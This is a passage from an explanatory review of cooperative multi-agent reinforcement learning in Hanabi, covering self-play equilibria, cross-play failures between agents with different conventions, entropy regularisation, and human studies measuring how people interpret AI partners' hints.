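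Bob's estimates depend on Alice's past actions in the same way. Hu and colleagues point out that the value of a policy, given what one player has seen, is undefined until we specify which policy the players followed up to that point, because that earlier policy determines which hidden cards are likely. A trained network outputs a single number for each action, with no separate setting for how reliable the partner is.

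The Climb Game shows how strongly a partner's habits affect these estimates. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use it to study why learners miss the best joint choice. Both players receive the payoff shown:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
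| **Agent chooses B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent chooses C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With a partner that chooses at random, A averages −6.3 points, B averages −5.7 and C averages 1.7, so both players move towards C. Once the partner mostly chooses C, the agent scores more with B, and the partner then switches to B too. They stop at B with 7 points each, because a player who tried A alone would lose 30. If the partner chose A more than about 73% of the time and B otherwise, A would be the agent's best choice, and the pair could reach 11.

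*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that agents still got stuck in this game when trained with a value estimate based on everyone's actions.

Researchers have therefore built learners that give less weight to bad results their teammates may have caused. Hysteretic Q-learning makes smaller corrections after bad surprises than after good ones. Lenient learners at first ignore many results that would lower an estimate. The method of Palmer and colleagues discards whole episodes whose reward falls outside an expected range. This makes sense if bad results come from random exploration that will later stop. But it also removes the −30 from the agent's experience, which is the result the agent most needs to learn from if its partner really does make mistakes.

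### Why exploration is not practice with mistakes

Agents encounter random actions in training, but these provide very little practice with an error-prone partner. In a common scheme, each agent usually takes the action it rates highest, called the greedy action, and takes a random legal action with probability η.

If Alice explores on one move in ten and has 20 legal moves, the chance that she gives one particular hint by accident is 0.1/20, or 0.005. In the earlier example, where a card is playable with probability 0.25 and Alice means to hint it whenever it is playable, Bob should still be 98% sure that a hinted card is playable. That corresponds to an error rate of about 0.006, far below the 0.11 at which he should stop playing hinted cards. Most training games contain much less exploration than this. Hu and Foerster ran 80 processes with exploration rates from 0.1 down to one in a hundred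 million, and half of them explored less than once in 30,000 moves.

The random moves are also isolated, because Alice goes straight back to the shared convention after each one. A partner who plays *Referential Sieve* departs from Bob's convention in the same way every time, and isolated random moves will almost never produce a whole game like that.

Designers of Hanabi agents have mostly tried to remove the effects of exploration, because it makes signals harder to learn. Hu and Foerster show this with the likelihood from Bayes' rule. If $a^*(h)$ is Alice's greedy action when Bob holds hand $h$, and $|U|$ is the number of legal moves, then

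$$\pi(a \mid h) = (1-\eta)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*(h)] + \frac{\eta}{|U|}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the first term picks out the hands for which Alice would have chosen this action. The second term is the same for every hand, which leaves some of Bob's old belief in place. He therefore learns less from her action, and at η = 1 he learns nothing from it.

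The Simplified Action Decoder keeps exploration from obscuring what actions mean during training. On each turn, Alice's network selects both a greedy action and an exploratory one. The game executes the exploratory action, but Bob's network also receives the greedy one as an extra input, so he can learn what Alice's intended actions mean while she continues to explore. Agents don't explore during testing, so the extra input is the same as the executed action.

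In a small signalling game with a maximum score of 10, this raised the average score from about 9.5 to 9.97. In five-player Hanabi, the average rose from 21.18 for the better baseline to 22.06, but in two-player Hanabi it barely changed (23.83 to 23.87).

This method also makes it harder for Bob to recognize a slip after training. During training, Bob's network can detect when Alice's action was accidental because the two inputs differ. If a new partner later says "red" but means "green", the program enters "red" for both inputs, which in training always meant that Alice intended to say "red".

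### Why an equilibrium gives no guarantee

Hu and colleagues note in their paper on other-play that when self-play converges, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this protects an agent against any opponent.

Let $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ be an equilibrium, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the players' expected payoffs. Player 2 cannot gain by switching to another policy $\pi_2$:

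$$u_2(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \le u_2(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$$

In a zero-sum game, $u_1 = -u_2$, so reversing the signs gives

$$u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \ge u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$$

Player 1 therefore gets at least the equilibrium payoff, however player 2 plays. In a cooperative game, $u_1 = u_2$, so the first inequality also applies to player 1. If the partner deviates, player 1 can get at *most* the equilibrium payoff, and nothing limits how much worse the result can be.

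*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) suggests that self-play agents did well against human experts in games such as Go and StarCraft, without ever training with people, because an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent.

Equilibria in two-player zero-sum games are also interchangeable, meaning that the players can follow different equilibria without changing the payoff. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses that neither this property nor the guarantee carries over to games in general. In the lever game, any two players who pull the same lever are in equilibrium, but players who follow different equilibria pull different levers and score nothing.

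Training for the worst possible partner wouldn't solve the problem in Hanabi. A partner who plays a card blindly every turn will almost certainly lose all three lives, whatever Bob does. Every policy therefore scores about zero in the worst case, so the worst case gives no reason to choose one over another.

### Selten's trembling-hand test

The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter kind of equilibrium in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). His earlier definition had not resolved all the problems that arise in parts of a game the players never reach. The new one assumes that every action has some small chance of happening by accident.

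An equilibrium $\pi^*$ is trembling-hand perfect if there is a sequence of policies $\pi^1, \pi^2, \ldots$ that converges to $\pi^*$, where every policy in the sequence gives every action positive probability and each player's $\pi_i^*$ is a best response to the other players' parts of every policy in the sequence.

Kalai and Samet (1984) illustrate the idea with a game in which two players each choose H or L. Each earns 1 if both choose L and nothing otherwise. If both choose H, neither gains by switching alone, so (H, H) is an equilibrium. But if there is any chance the partner chooses L by accident, L is the better choice. The test therefore rejects (H, H) and keeps (L, L).

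This looks like the robustness that self-play lacks, but the test can favour a fragile choice. Suppose Bob and Alice share these payoffs:

| | Alice chooses A | Alice chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob chooses A** | 10 | −30 |
| **Bob chooses B** | 7 | 7 |

If Alice intends A but slips to B at rate ε, Bob's choice of A is worth

$$10(1-\varepsilon) - 30\varepsilon = 10 - 40\varepsilon$$

B always gives him 7, so he should choose B when ε is above 0.075. At an error rate of 0.1, for example, A is worth only 6.

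Yet (A, A) passes Selten's test. The test requires only some sequence of shrinking errors, which we can start below 0.075. A is then Bob's best choice throughout, and it is Alice's best choice whenever Bob has any chance of choosing A.

The test even rejects (B, B), the equilibrium in which Bob is safe. If Bob always chooses B, Alice's choice makes no difference, but if he might choose A by accident, she should choose A too. Choosing B is therefore weakly dominated for Alice, meaning that it is never better than A and sometimes worse. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes that the test rules out all weakly dominated policies in two-player games.

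Garrido-Merchán interprets the shrinking errors as an exploration rate, η, that falls to zero during training. In this game, a random action is B half the time, so Alice's error rate is η/2. While η is above 0.15, Bob learns to prefer B. Once it falls below that, he learns to prefer A, and if training continues long enough, he finishes with a policy that suits only a partner who almost never errs. To keep Bob choosing B, training would have to maintain a realistic error rate to the end, an approach a later section examines.

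Trembling-hand perfection helps even less with a partner who follows another convention. In the original lever game, with ten equally good levers, all ten matching choices are trembling-hand perfect. If Alice almost always pulls lever 3, Bob should too, even if she occasionally pulls another lever by accident. But if Bob learned this convention and then plays with a partner who learned to pull lever 7, he will still pull lever 3 and score nothing.

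## How far do scores fall when partners follow different conventions?

Between 2019 and 2021, Hanabi agents that scored more than 20 points with copies of themselves often scored close to zero with partners that had learned other conventions. Some self-play agents from 2025 score almost as well with separately trained agents of the same kind as with copies of themselves, but they might still do badly with unfamiliar kinds of partners.

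### Separately trained agents

Bard and colleagues tested two learning methods. They trained the Actor-Critic Hanabi Agent (ACHA), which has memory of earlier turns, for 20 billion turns. They trained Rainbow, a form of Q-learning with no memory beyond the last action, for 100 million turns.

The ten best two-player ACHA agents from 50 separate runs and the best Rainbow agent played 1,000 games in every possible pairing. Each agent averaged at least 20 points with a copy of itself. Scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored essentially zero with every other partner. The same happened in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another.

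The clashing colour hints described earlier help explain this. The ACHA agent that treats a colour hint as permission to discard throws away its fourth card 37% to 45% of the time after a hint of any colour. If a new partner names a colour to get a card played, the agent may discard its fourth card instead.

Separate Rainbow runs, however, learned much the same convention, in which naming a rank usually means the partner's newest card is playable. In two of these runs, the partner played its newest card about half the time after hearing "1", "2" or "3". Bard and colleagues suggest two reasons for this similarity. An agent that remembers only one action has fewer conventions available to it. Rainbow agents also explore so much at first that they lose every game, so all runs may start learning from similar estimates near zero.

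Stronger agents had the same problem as ACHA. Hu and colleagues evaluated twelve agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, which averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. They averaged 0.83 with a network trained to imitate people's online games. The best agents in the same comparison averaged more than 16 with that network, so much higher scores with it were possible.

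### How one training setting changes the result

Self-play does not have to produce these low scores. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the entropy bonus in independent PPO, a standard self-play method. During training, this bonus rewards an agent for spreading its choices over several actions. After training, the agent always takes the action to which its policy assigns the highest probability.

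| Players | Small bonus: with a copy | Small bonus: with other runs | Large bonus: with a copy | Large bonus: with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The small bonus had a weight of 0.01, and the large one 0.05 (0.08 with five players). In the four-player game, the larger bonus lowered the self-play score by a quarter of a point and raised the cross-play score by almost 24 points. A researcher who looked only at self-play scores would have chosen the smaller bonus.

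Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, whatever its starting point. That policy also treats interchangeable things, such as Hanabi's colours, alike. But the bonus can be too large for agents to learn anything useful. In the game Yokai, agents from separate runs agreed only once the bonus was so large that they played very badly.

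*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) also found that a larger bonus greatly improved cross-play in Hanabi with three or four colours. However, agents from separate runs still scored very low in two Overcooked kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The bonus may have been too small there. In Forkel and colleagues' Overcooked tests, cross-play could keep improving as the bonus weight rose to 0.5, while the earlier Overcooked studies they cite used at most 0.1.

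### Rule-based partners

In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) paired Rainbow agents, which play well with each other, with seven simple rule-based programs to test whether their way of playing works with anyone. Two of the programs play so recklessly that they score zero even with copies of themselves. The other five rely mostly on the literal content of hints. IGGI, Internal and Outer play only cards they know to be safe, while VDB and Piers also play cards that are more than 60% likely to be safe.

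Five separately trained Rainbow agents averaged between 18.3 and 19.3 points with each other. With the five competent programs, they averaged only 5.2 to 6.5. Those programs averaged 14.8 when paired with one another, so they can cooperate with partners that don't share their exact rules. The Rainbow agents did best with VDB and Piers, at about 8 points. Canaan and colleagues suggest this is because Rainbow agents tend to hint playable cards, and these two programs will act on a hint before they are certain.

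Even agents from different Rainbow runs don't always play well together. Jeon and Kim (2023), in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games Hanabi*, trained eleven agents, and most pairs averaged more than 10 points. But one agent, which averaged 19.58 with a copy of itself, failed with all ten others. If one run in eleven produces such an agent, five runs will include none about 62% of the time, so Canaan and colleagues could easily have missed the problem.

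Jeon and Kim also compared the actions each pair of Rainbow agents would choose in the same 86,000 or so situations. The more often two agents disagreed, the lower they scored together, with a correlation of −0.978. But the odd agent was in ten of the 55 pairs and may account for much of the correlation.

Canaan and colleagues then tried the reverse, training new Rainbow agents with the rule-based programs and testing them with copies of themselves.

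| Training partner | Score with that partner | Score with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| IGGI | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Outer | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| VDB | 15.9 | 1.7 |
| Internal | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| Piers | 15.2 | 4.2 |

Canaan and colleagues offer an explanation for the two lowest scores. IGGI and Outer prefer to hint playable cards, so a Rainbow agent can learn to play whatever they hint. But both programs play only cards known to be safe, so the agent can hint unplayable cards without causing a misplay, and it never learns to stop. When two copies of the agent play together, each hints cards without regard to whether they are playable, and the other plays them.

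Training with more varied partners helped only a little. A Rainbow agent that trained with all seven programs averaged 16.3 points with IGGI and 15.8 with Piers, but 5.6 with a copy of itself.

### What an average can hide

Hu and colleagues give a simple example of a misleading average. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob with a lamp. Bob guesses the animal, and the team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Some self-play agents learned that "on" means cat, and others that it means dog. When these agents were paired with each other, about half of the pairs scored +10 and the rest −10, so the average was close to zero even though no pair scored close to zero.

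Hanabi can produce the same pattern, because a third misplay reduces the score to zero. Simplified Action Decoder agents averaged 7.29 points with partners that favour rank hints. They might have scored about seven in every game, or 22 in a third of their games and zero in the rest. To improve, the team would need to get more out of its hints in the first case and stop misplaying in the second.

If a study reports how much the scores vary, we can sometimes rule out one explanation. Suppose a team averages $m$ points with standard deviation $s$, and scores above zero in a share $p$ of its games. Those games average $m/p$ points, so the mean squared score over all games is at least $p(m/p)^2 = m^2/p$. The mean squared score also equals $m^2 + s^2$, which gives

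$$p \ge \frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

In Canaan and colleagues' tests, the best Rainbow agent averaged 8.94 points with VDB, and no pairing of these Rainbow agents with a rule-based program had a standard deviation above 5.32. The pair therefore avoided losing all its lives in at least 74% of games. Those games averaged at most 12 points, compared with 16 overall when VDB plays with a copy of itself, so lost games alone cannot explain the low score. The pair probably also wasted many hints, since VDB doesn't know Rainbow's convention and understands only the literal content of its hints.

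Averaging scores over different partners hides just as much. The agents that averaged 7.29 with partners favouring rank hints averaged 0.18 with a partner trained to favour colour hints. A test with equal numbers of each type of partner would give an average of about 3.7, and a researcher could raise or lower that average by changing the mix.

### What cross-play can and cannot show

A low cross-play score shows that two agents work badly together, but not why. They may follow different conventions, or one may be a weak player. An agent may also reach situations it never met in training, as the robot did when its partner offered the parcel a second late. Canaan and colleagues could not say whether their Rainbow agents more often misled their partners or misread them.

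A trained agent that always takes its highest-rated action follows its own policy exactly, but people sometimes slip, and a network that imitates people may copy their slips. A low score with a person or such a network can therefore reflect unfamiliar conventions, slips and weak play all at once.

Researchers can at least check for weak play. Jeon and Kim count a pairing as a failure only if it scores less than either agent does with a copy of itself. Before comparing implementations in Yokai, Wolski and colleagues excluded those whose agents played badly in self-play. To isolate the effect of conventions, a test should change only the convention. Hu and colleagues came close with the partner that favours colour hints, which they trained with an added reward for such hints early on.

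A high cross-play score can also mislead, because agents trained by the same method may share an unusual convention. Rainbow agents score about 19 with each other but about 6 with competent rule-based partners. A version of the Simplified Action Decoder that also learned to predict whether its own cards were playable averaged 21.1 with agents from other training runs but only 9.2 with people, according to earlier results collected in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021).

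It therefore helps to report scores with partners trained by the same method separately from scores with other partners, as *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) does. Its agent, R3D2, trained in self-play and scored about as well with agents from other training runs as with a copy of itself. The paper also reports tests with agents trained by other methods. Forkel and colleagues' score of 24.45 points comes only from partners trained by the same method, so we can't infer from it how those agents would do with a person.

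### Which agent do people prefer?

Siu and colleagues asked 29 people to play with SmartBot, the rule-based program, and with an agent trained using Other-Play, a method designed for zero-shot coordination, which a later section explains. After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and three with the other. Participants didn't know which agent they were playing with, and the order varied between them.

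The two agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but each agent played only 87 games and the results varied widely, so this doesn't show that they were equally good. The study defines the score as the number of cards on the stacks and doesn't mention giving teams a zero for losing all their lives. If teams kept their points when they lost, the scores may understate any difference in how often they lost.

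People clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand, felt that it understood them better, and considered it the better player. Only the question about which agent demanded more mental effort had no clear winner. Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One participant complained after it ignored several hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

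Siu and colleagues counted 19 participants as experts and 10 as novices, based on the participants' self-ratings. Both groups rated SmartBot about the same, but the experts rated Other-Play much lower than the novices did.

Some people preferred the agent they scored lower with. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. All three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play did the same.

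SmartBot is a surprising favourite, because it treats every partner as another SmartBot and can form false beliefs when the partner isn't one. But its rules resemble common human conventions, so people often play the way it expects. Siu and colleagues point out that Other-Play assumes its partner also trained for zero-shot coordination. People don't learn Hanabi that way. Some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card". If a person names a colour to get a card played and the agent discards a card instead, it will seem to have ignored the hint.

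This suggests that people can enjoy playing with an agent that makes the perfect-teammate assumption, as long as its conventions are familiar. The assumption may still have done harm. Siu and colleagues single out four participants who did well with Other-Play, and with SmartBot they averaged between 9 and 18 points per game. SmartBot averages about 23 with a copy of itself. The gap may come from false beliefs, human mistakes or both.

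A larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025), makes the preference for SmartBot less certain. In that study, 241 people each played with two of eight agents, and SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings for teamwork. Experience may explain the difference from the first study, where most participants were experts and the novices rated the two agents about equally. Agents trained with off-belief learning were among the highest rated, so people don't dislike agents merely because they learned by themselves.

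The follow-up also tested whether an agent's cross-play score, its average score with other kinds of agent, predicts how people rate its teamwork. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation was only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The score a person achieved with the agent correlated somewhat more strongly with the teamwork rating, at 0.20.

Participants could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to determine that the card would not fit. Some trained agents, such as the Bayesian Action Decoder's, make such plays to send a signal, but a person who doesn't know the convention sees only that the play lost a life.

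## When do people read more into a hint than the partner meant?

People read too much into a hint when they assume a purpose the partner didn't have. This probably happened in an experiment with Outer, an agent that sometimes gives hints just to pass on information. People were as ready to play a card after Outer's hints as after hints from two agents that use them to prompt a particular move, but the plays after Outer's hints failed about four times as often. Other explanations are possible, because the records show which cards people played but not why.

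### How to calculate the convention gap

To find the convention gap, Fukushima and colleagues first count cards to calculate the misplay rate expected from a hint's literal content alone.

Suppose hints have told Bob that one of his cards is red or blue and isn't a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card is playable only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. Bob can see a red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and a blue 3 in Alice's hand and the discard pile. The blue stack contains a blue 2 and the other blue 3.

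| | Red 2 | Red 3 | Red 4 | Red 5 | Blue 2 | Blue 3 | Blue 4 | Blue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in the game | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Copies Bob can see | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies he cannot see | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob cannot see eight of these cards, and three of the eight are playable (one red 2 and two blue 4s), so the literal probability of a misplay is 5/8.

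In this example, Bob has no information about his other cards. If hints showed that one of them was the last unseen red 2, this card could not be a red 2. The full calculation therefore considers every hand $x$ that fits all the hints and counts the number of ways, $W(x)$, to deal it from the unseen cards. The literal misplay probability is the share of those deals in which the chosen card doesn't fit:

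$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_{x:\ \text{card does not fit}} W(x)}{\sum_x W(x)}$$

For $N$ plays, let $y_i$ be 1 if play $i$ was a misplay and 0 if it succeeded. The convention gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

If 100 plays each had a literal misplay probability of 5/8 and 20 failed, the gap would be 62.5 − 20 = 42.5 percentage points.

### When the gap must be zero

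Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap is zero, on average over many games, under three conditions:

1. The shuffle is fair, so every order of the deck is equally likely.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal content they reveal.
3. The player acts only on what the game has shown them.

The proof applies Bayes' rule to every order of the deck that fits what Bob has seen so far. These orders were equally likely before the game. By the second condition, Alice would have made her choices with the same probability under each order, and by the third, the same holds for Bob's choices. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the orders' probabilities by the same number, so they remain equally likely. Since $\hat p$ counts them equally, it is the true probability of a misplay.

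Alice satisfies the second condition if she hints at random, like the partner described earlier, and tosses a coin to choose between colour and rank. If exactly two of Bob's five cards are red, she says "red" with probability 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/5, whatever his other cards are. If she preferred to hint playable cards, she would say "red" more often when a red card was playable, and the condition would fail.

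Bob cannot change the average gap by misreading the random Alice. If he treats every hint as an instruction to play, he will misplay often, but the cards he plays will have equally high literal misplay probabilities. Fukushima and colleagues simulated players with random partners and found a gap of −0.01 percentage points over 2.06 million plays. The average literal misplay probability of the chosen cards ranged from 11% for the most cautious player to 71% for the most reckless.

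If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap therefore shows that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some other way. It does not show whether the player understood those choices.

### People with people and with AI partners

Fukushima and colleagues compared the 425 hanab.live games described earlier with recorded games between people and AI partners and with simulated games between rule-based programs. (The gaps below come from unrounded rates.)

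| Who played | Plays | Predicted misplays | Observed misplays | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Programs with programs | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The programs' gap is small mainly because they play cautiously. On 82% of their plays, the literal information already proved that the card would fit, so those plays could not add to the gap, however informative the partner's hints were.

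People with AI partners still misplayed much less than the literal information predicted, so the agents' choices did tell them something about their cards. But the picture changes when we separate the plays by how many hints had pointed at the card:

| Hints pointing at the card | People with people: predicted | Observed | People with AI partners: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 22.3% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
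| One | 41.1% | 5.5% | 48.9% | 24.2% |
| Two or more | 3.3% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 7.4% |

Untouched cards, which no hint had pointed at, made up only about 5% of plays in either group. In human pairs, these plays failed far less often than the literal information predicted, but with AI partners they failed more often.

Conventions can explain how human pairs succeeded with these cards. In *Referential Sieve*, for example, Alice says "red" to get Bob to play the blue 1 beside his red card. Often, a hint about other cards had ruled out a colour or rank for the untouched card. Human pairs misplayed 14.9% of such cards, but 48.6% of untouched cards for which hints had ruled nothing out. The literal predictions for the two groups were almost the same (67.9% and 70.9%), so the ruled-out colours and ranks cannot account for the difference. Players probably inferred something from the partner's decision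 to hint the other cards. With AI partners, such a hint made no clear difference (83.9% and 84.7%).

An untouched card can be a worse bet than the literal count suggests if the partner usually hints playable cards first. The literal information gave these cards about a 28% chance of being playable when people had AI partners. If a playable card was half as likely as an unplayable one to have gone without a hint, that chance falls to

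$$\frac{0.28 \times 0.5}{0.28 \times 0.5 + 0.72} \approx 0.16$$

which matches the success rate people achieved. To avoid these misplays, they would have had to read more into the agent's *failure* to hint the card.

### Three agents with different reasons for hinting

The games with AI partners come from an experiment in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017), which tested three agents called Outer, Intentional and Full.

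Outer follows a strategy by Osawa, as does the separate version that Canaan and colleagues paired with Rainbow agents. It plays a card only when it knows the card fits. If it can hint at a playable card in the partner's hand, it names either the colour or the rank at random. Otherwise, it may hint at any card, naming a colour or rank it hasn't yet told the partner. Such a hint is useful to a partner who collects information and waits to play a card until sure it fits.

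In an example from Eger and colleagues, a player holds four red cards, none of them playable. A hint of "red" gives the player a lot of information about the hand, but a human player is likely to conclude that one of the red cards is playable.

Intentional is designed to prevent this misunderstanding. It first chooses a goal for each of the partner's cards: play it, discard it, keep it, or discard it if convenient. It then predicts how the partner would respond to each possible hint. It assumes that people will play a hinted card if it might be playable, discard it if it can't be playable but might be expendable, and leave other cards alone. It rejects any hint that it expects to cause an unwanted play or discard.

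In the *Referential Sieve* deal, Bob holds a blue 1 and a red 3. Intentional would not say "red", because it predicts that Bob would then play the red 3, which could be a red 1 for all he knows. It could say "blue", because its goal is for Bob to play the blue 1.

Full chooses hints the same way, but it also applies this prediction to the hints it receives. If its partner points at a card that might be playable, Full plays that card. Full therefore assumes informative intent, one of the three parts of the perfect-teammate assumption.

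Eger and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each pairing of agents, using the same shuffles for every pairing. They counted the cards on the stacks even when a team lost all its lives.

| Pair | Average score |
|---|---|
| Intentional and Intentional | 12.6 |
| Full and Intentional | 14.6 |
| Full and Full | 17.1 |
| Intentional and Outer | 13.0 |
| Full and Outer | 6.9 |

Full and Intentional differ only in how they read hints, so the difference between their scores is the effect of assuming intent. This assumption raised the score by 2 points when the partner was Intentional, but lowered it by 6.1 when the partner was Outer, because Full treated Outer's randomly chosen hints as instructions.

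### What people did after a hint

In the experiment with people, 224 participants each finished at least one game. The server chose their partner at random for each game, and Eger and colleagues didn't tell them which agent it was or how it would behave. Participants could continue with further games after the first. The table gives the results that Fukushima and colleagues calculated from the game records:

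| | Full | Intentional | Outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards pointed at by the agent's hints that were playable | 57.4% | 59.3% | 43.5% |
| Hints after which the person played a card next | 56.6% | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| Misplays among those plays | 7.6% | 8.3% | 30.8% |
| Predicted misplays, all the person's plays | 38.5% | 37.9% | 40.6% |
| Observed misplays, all the person's plays | 14.4% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
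| Convention gap (points) | +24.1 | +20.2 | +6.2 |

People responded to Outer's hints about as often as to the others', although the cards Outer pointed at were less likely to be playable. If a misplay loses three times as many points as a success gains, as in the earlier example, a play right after one of Outer's hints lost an average of 0.23 points, while a play right after one of Full's gained about 0.70.

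These misplays decided most games with Outer. Teams lost their last life in 82% of games with Outer and 26% of games with Intentional, even though Outer itself misplayed only once in all its recorded games and Intentional misplayed three times. With lost games scored as zero, teams averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional.

Full ran the opposite risk, which was reading too much into people's hints. It made a mistake on 15.4% of its own plays, and 61% of its games ended when the team lost its last life. Among teams that survived, those with Full scored 18.5 points, compared with 16.4 for those with Intentional. But counting lost games as zero, teams with Full averaged only 7.2. Full's plays failed 16.9 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted, so people's hints did help it, but they were not reliable enough for it to act on them so freely.

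### Did people respond to signals that nobody sent?

People would naturally assume that a hint has a purpose. Bard and colleagues point out that computational models of how people work out a speaker's meaning depend on the speaker being cooperative and intending to say something useful. Outer is cooperative, but its hints don't always have the purpose a person would look for.

The risks people took with Outer fit this account. When they played a card that exactly one of Outer's hints had pointed at, the probability of a misplay, based on the literal information alone, averaged 55.5%. The actual failure rate was 44.7%, so the hints carried some extra information, but much less than with Full or Intentional, where such plays failed about 14% of the time.

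People also favoured recently hinted cards. With each turn after a hint, the odds of a person choosing the hinted card fell by about a third with AI partners and about a quarter in human pairs. A hint's literal content stays true as turns pass, so someone using only that content would have no direct reason to prefer a fresh hint. The estimates of this decline account for each card's literal misplay probability, but cards with the same probability may still differ in, for example, how useful they will be later.

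Eger and colleagues report that as participants became familiar with the experiment, scores with Full improved slightly while scores with Outer fell. They suggest that people learned to expect intentional hints, which made Outer's hints more misleading. However, participants chose whether to continue, so those who played later games may have differed from those who stopped.

A person who plays hinted cards out of habit could leave much the same record as one who thinks about why the partner gave the hint. Fukushima and colleagues simulated a player that always plays the newest card the latest hint pointed at. With IGGI, a rule-based program that hints playable cards, its gap was +15.5 percentage points. With another version of Outer, it was only +1.2. The gap therefore varied between partners even though the player had no model of them.

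People may also have seen that Outer's hints were weaker and decided to gamble anyway. On the turns when they played a card, the safest card, judging by the hints' literal content, would have failed 35.8% of the time, about as often as the card they chose (34.4%). Choosing a different card would therefore have helped little. They lost lives because they played a card instead of giving a hint or discarding.

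An assumption of good intent cannot explain every misplay, because a sensible partner would not ask for a play that is certain to fail. In games with AI partners, people made 1,205 plays with a literal misplay probability above 90%. Nearly all of them failed, and they account for about a third of people's misplays in these games. Most involved a card that exactly one hint had pointed at, so some people may have responded to the hint without checking the table. Others may have been careless or have given up on the game.

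The high failure rate of untouched cards is even weaker evidence that people imagined signals. Intentional and Full never give a hint to get an untouched card played, so anyone who played one because of their hints had misunderstood. But people may have played these cards for other reasons. In the simulated games, the program Flawed, which plays cards with as little as a 25% chance of fitting, misplayed 82.3% of its untouched cards, when the predicted rate was 68.6%. Flawed reads hints only literally, so it can't have imagined a signal.

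### Can we trust the comparisons?

Two participants made 53% of all the plays in the games with AI partners, while the median participant played only two games. The main result still holds if every participant counts equally, with misplay rates right after a hint of 29.2% with Outer, 8.2% with Full and 6.5% with Intentional. But the order of Full and Intentional changes, so we can't tell from these data which of them gives people better hints.

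The difference also appears within individuals. Among the 69 people who played with both Full and Outer, the misplay rate averaged 22.3 percentage points lower with Full, and 57 of them had a larger convention gap with Full. This rules out the explanation that Outer got weaker players, although the order of the games and learning between them could still affect the size of the difference.

The results for untouched cards are less certain. They rest on 778 plays, only 168 of them with Outer. With Full, the misplay rate was 5 points higher than predicted, but the uncertainty range for that difference included zero.

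Comparing human pairs with people who had AI partners is harder, because the hanab.live players came from a community that teaches conventions. Eger and colleagues recruited their participants through social media and board-game forums. Many of them played games very often, but they had no agreed conventions with their AI partner. The smaller gap with AI partners may therefore be partly due to differences between the two groups of people rather than to the agents.

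Fukushima and colleagues also kept only finished hanab.live games, which could have favoured successful teams. This selection doesn't seem to have created the large gap in human pairs, since the gap was even larger (+28.5 points) in the unfinished games they could analyse. But their proof doesn't cover this selection, because it applies only to plays selected using what the player knew at the time, and players don't know then whether the game will finish.

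A better comparison would have the same people play with both kinds of partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) did this with 94 people, who each played two games with another person and two with each of two agents. Applying the convention gap to games like these would remove the difference between the groups of players. To separate belief from habit, researchers could also tell some players that their partner chooses certain hints at random. If those players acted on Outer's hints less readily than the others did, that would be good evidence that people had been responding to an intention they assumed was behind the hints.

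## What happens when a partner slips, breaks down or turns hostile?

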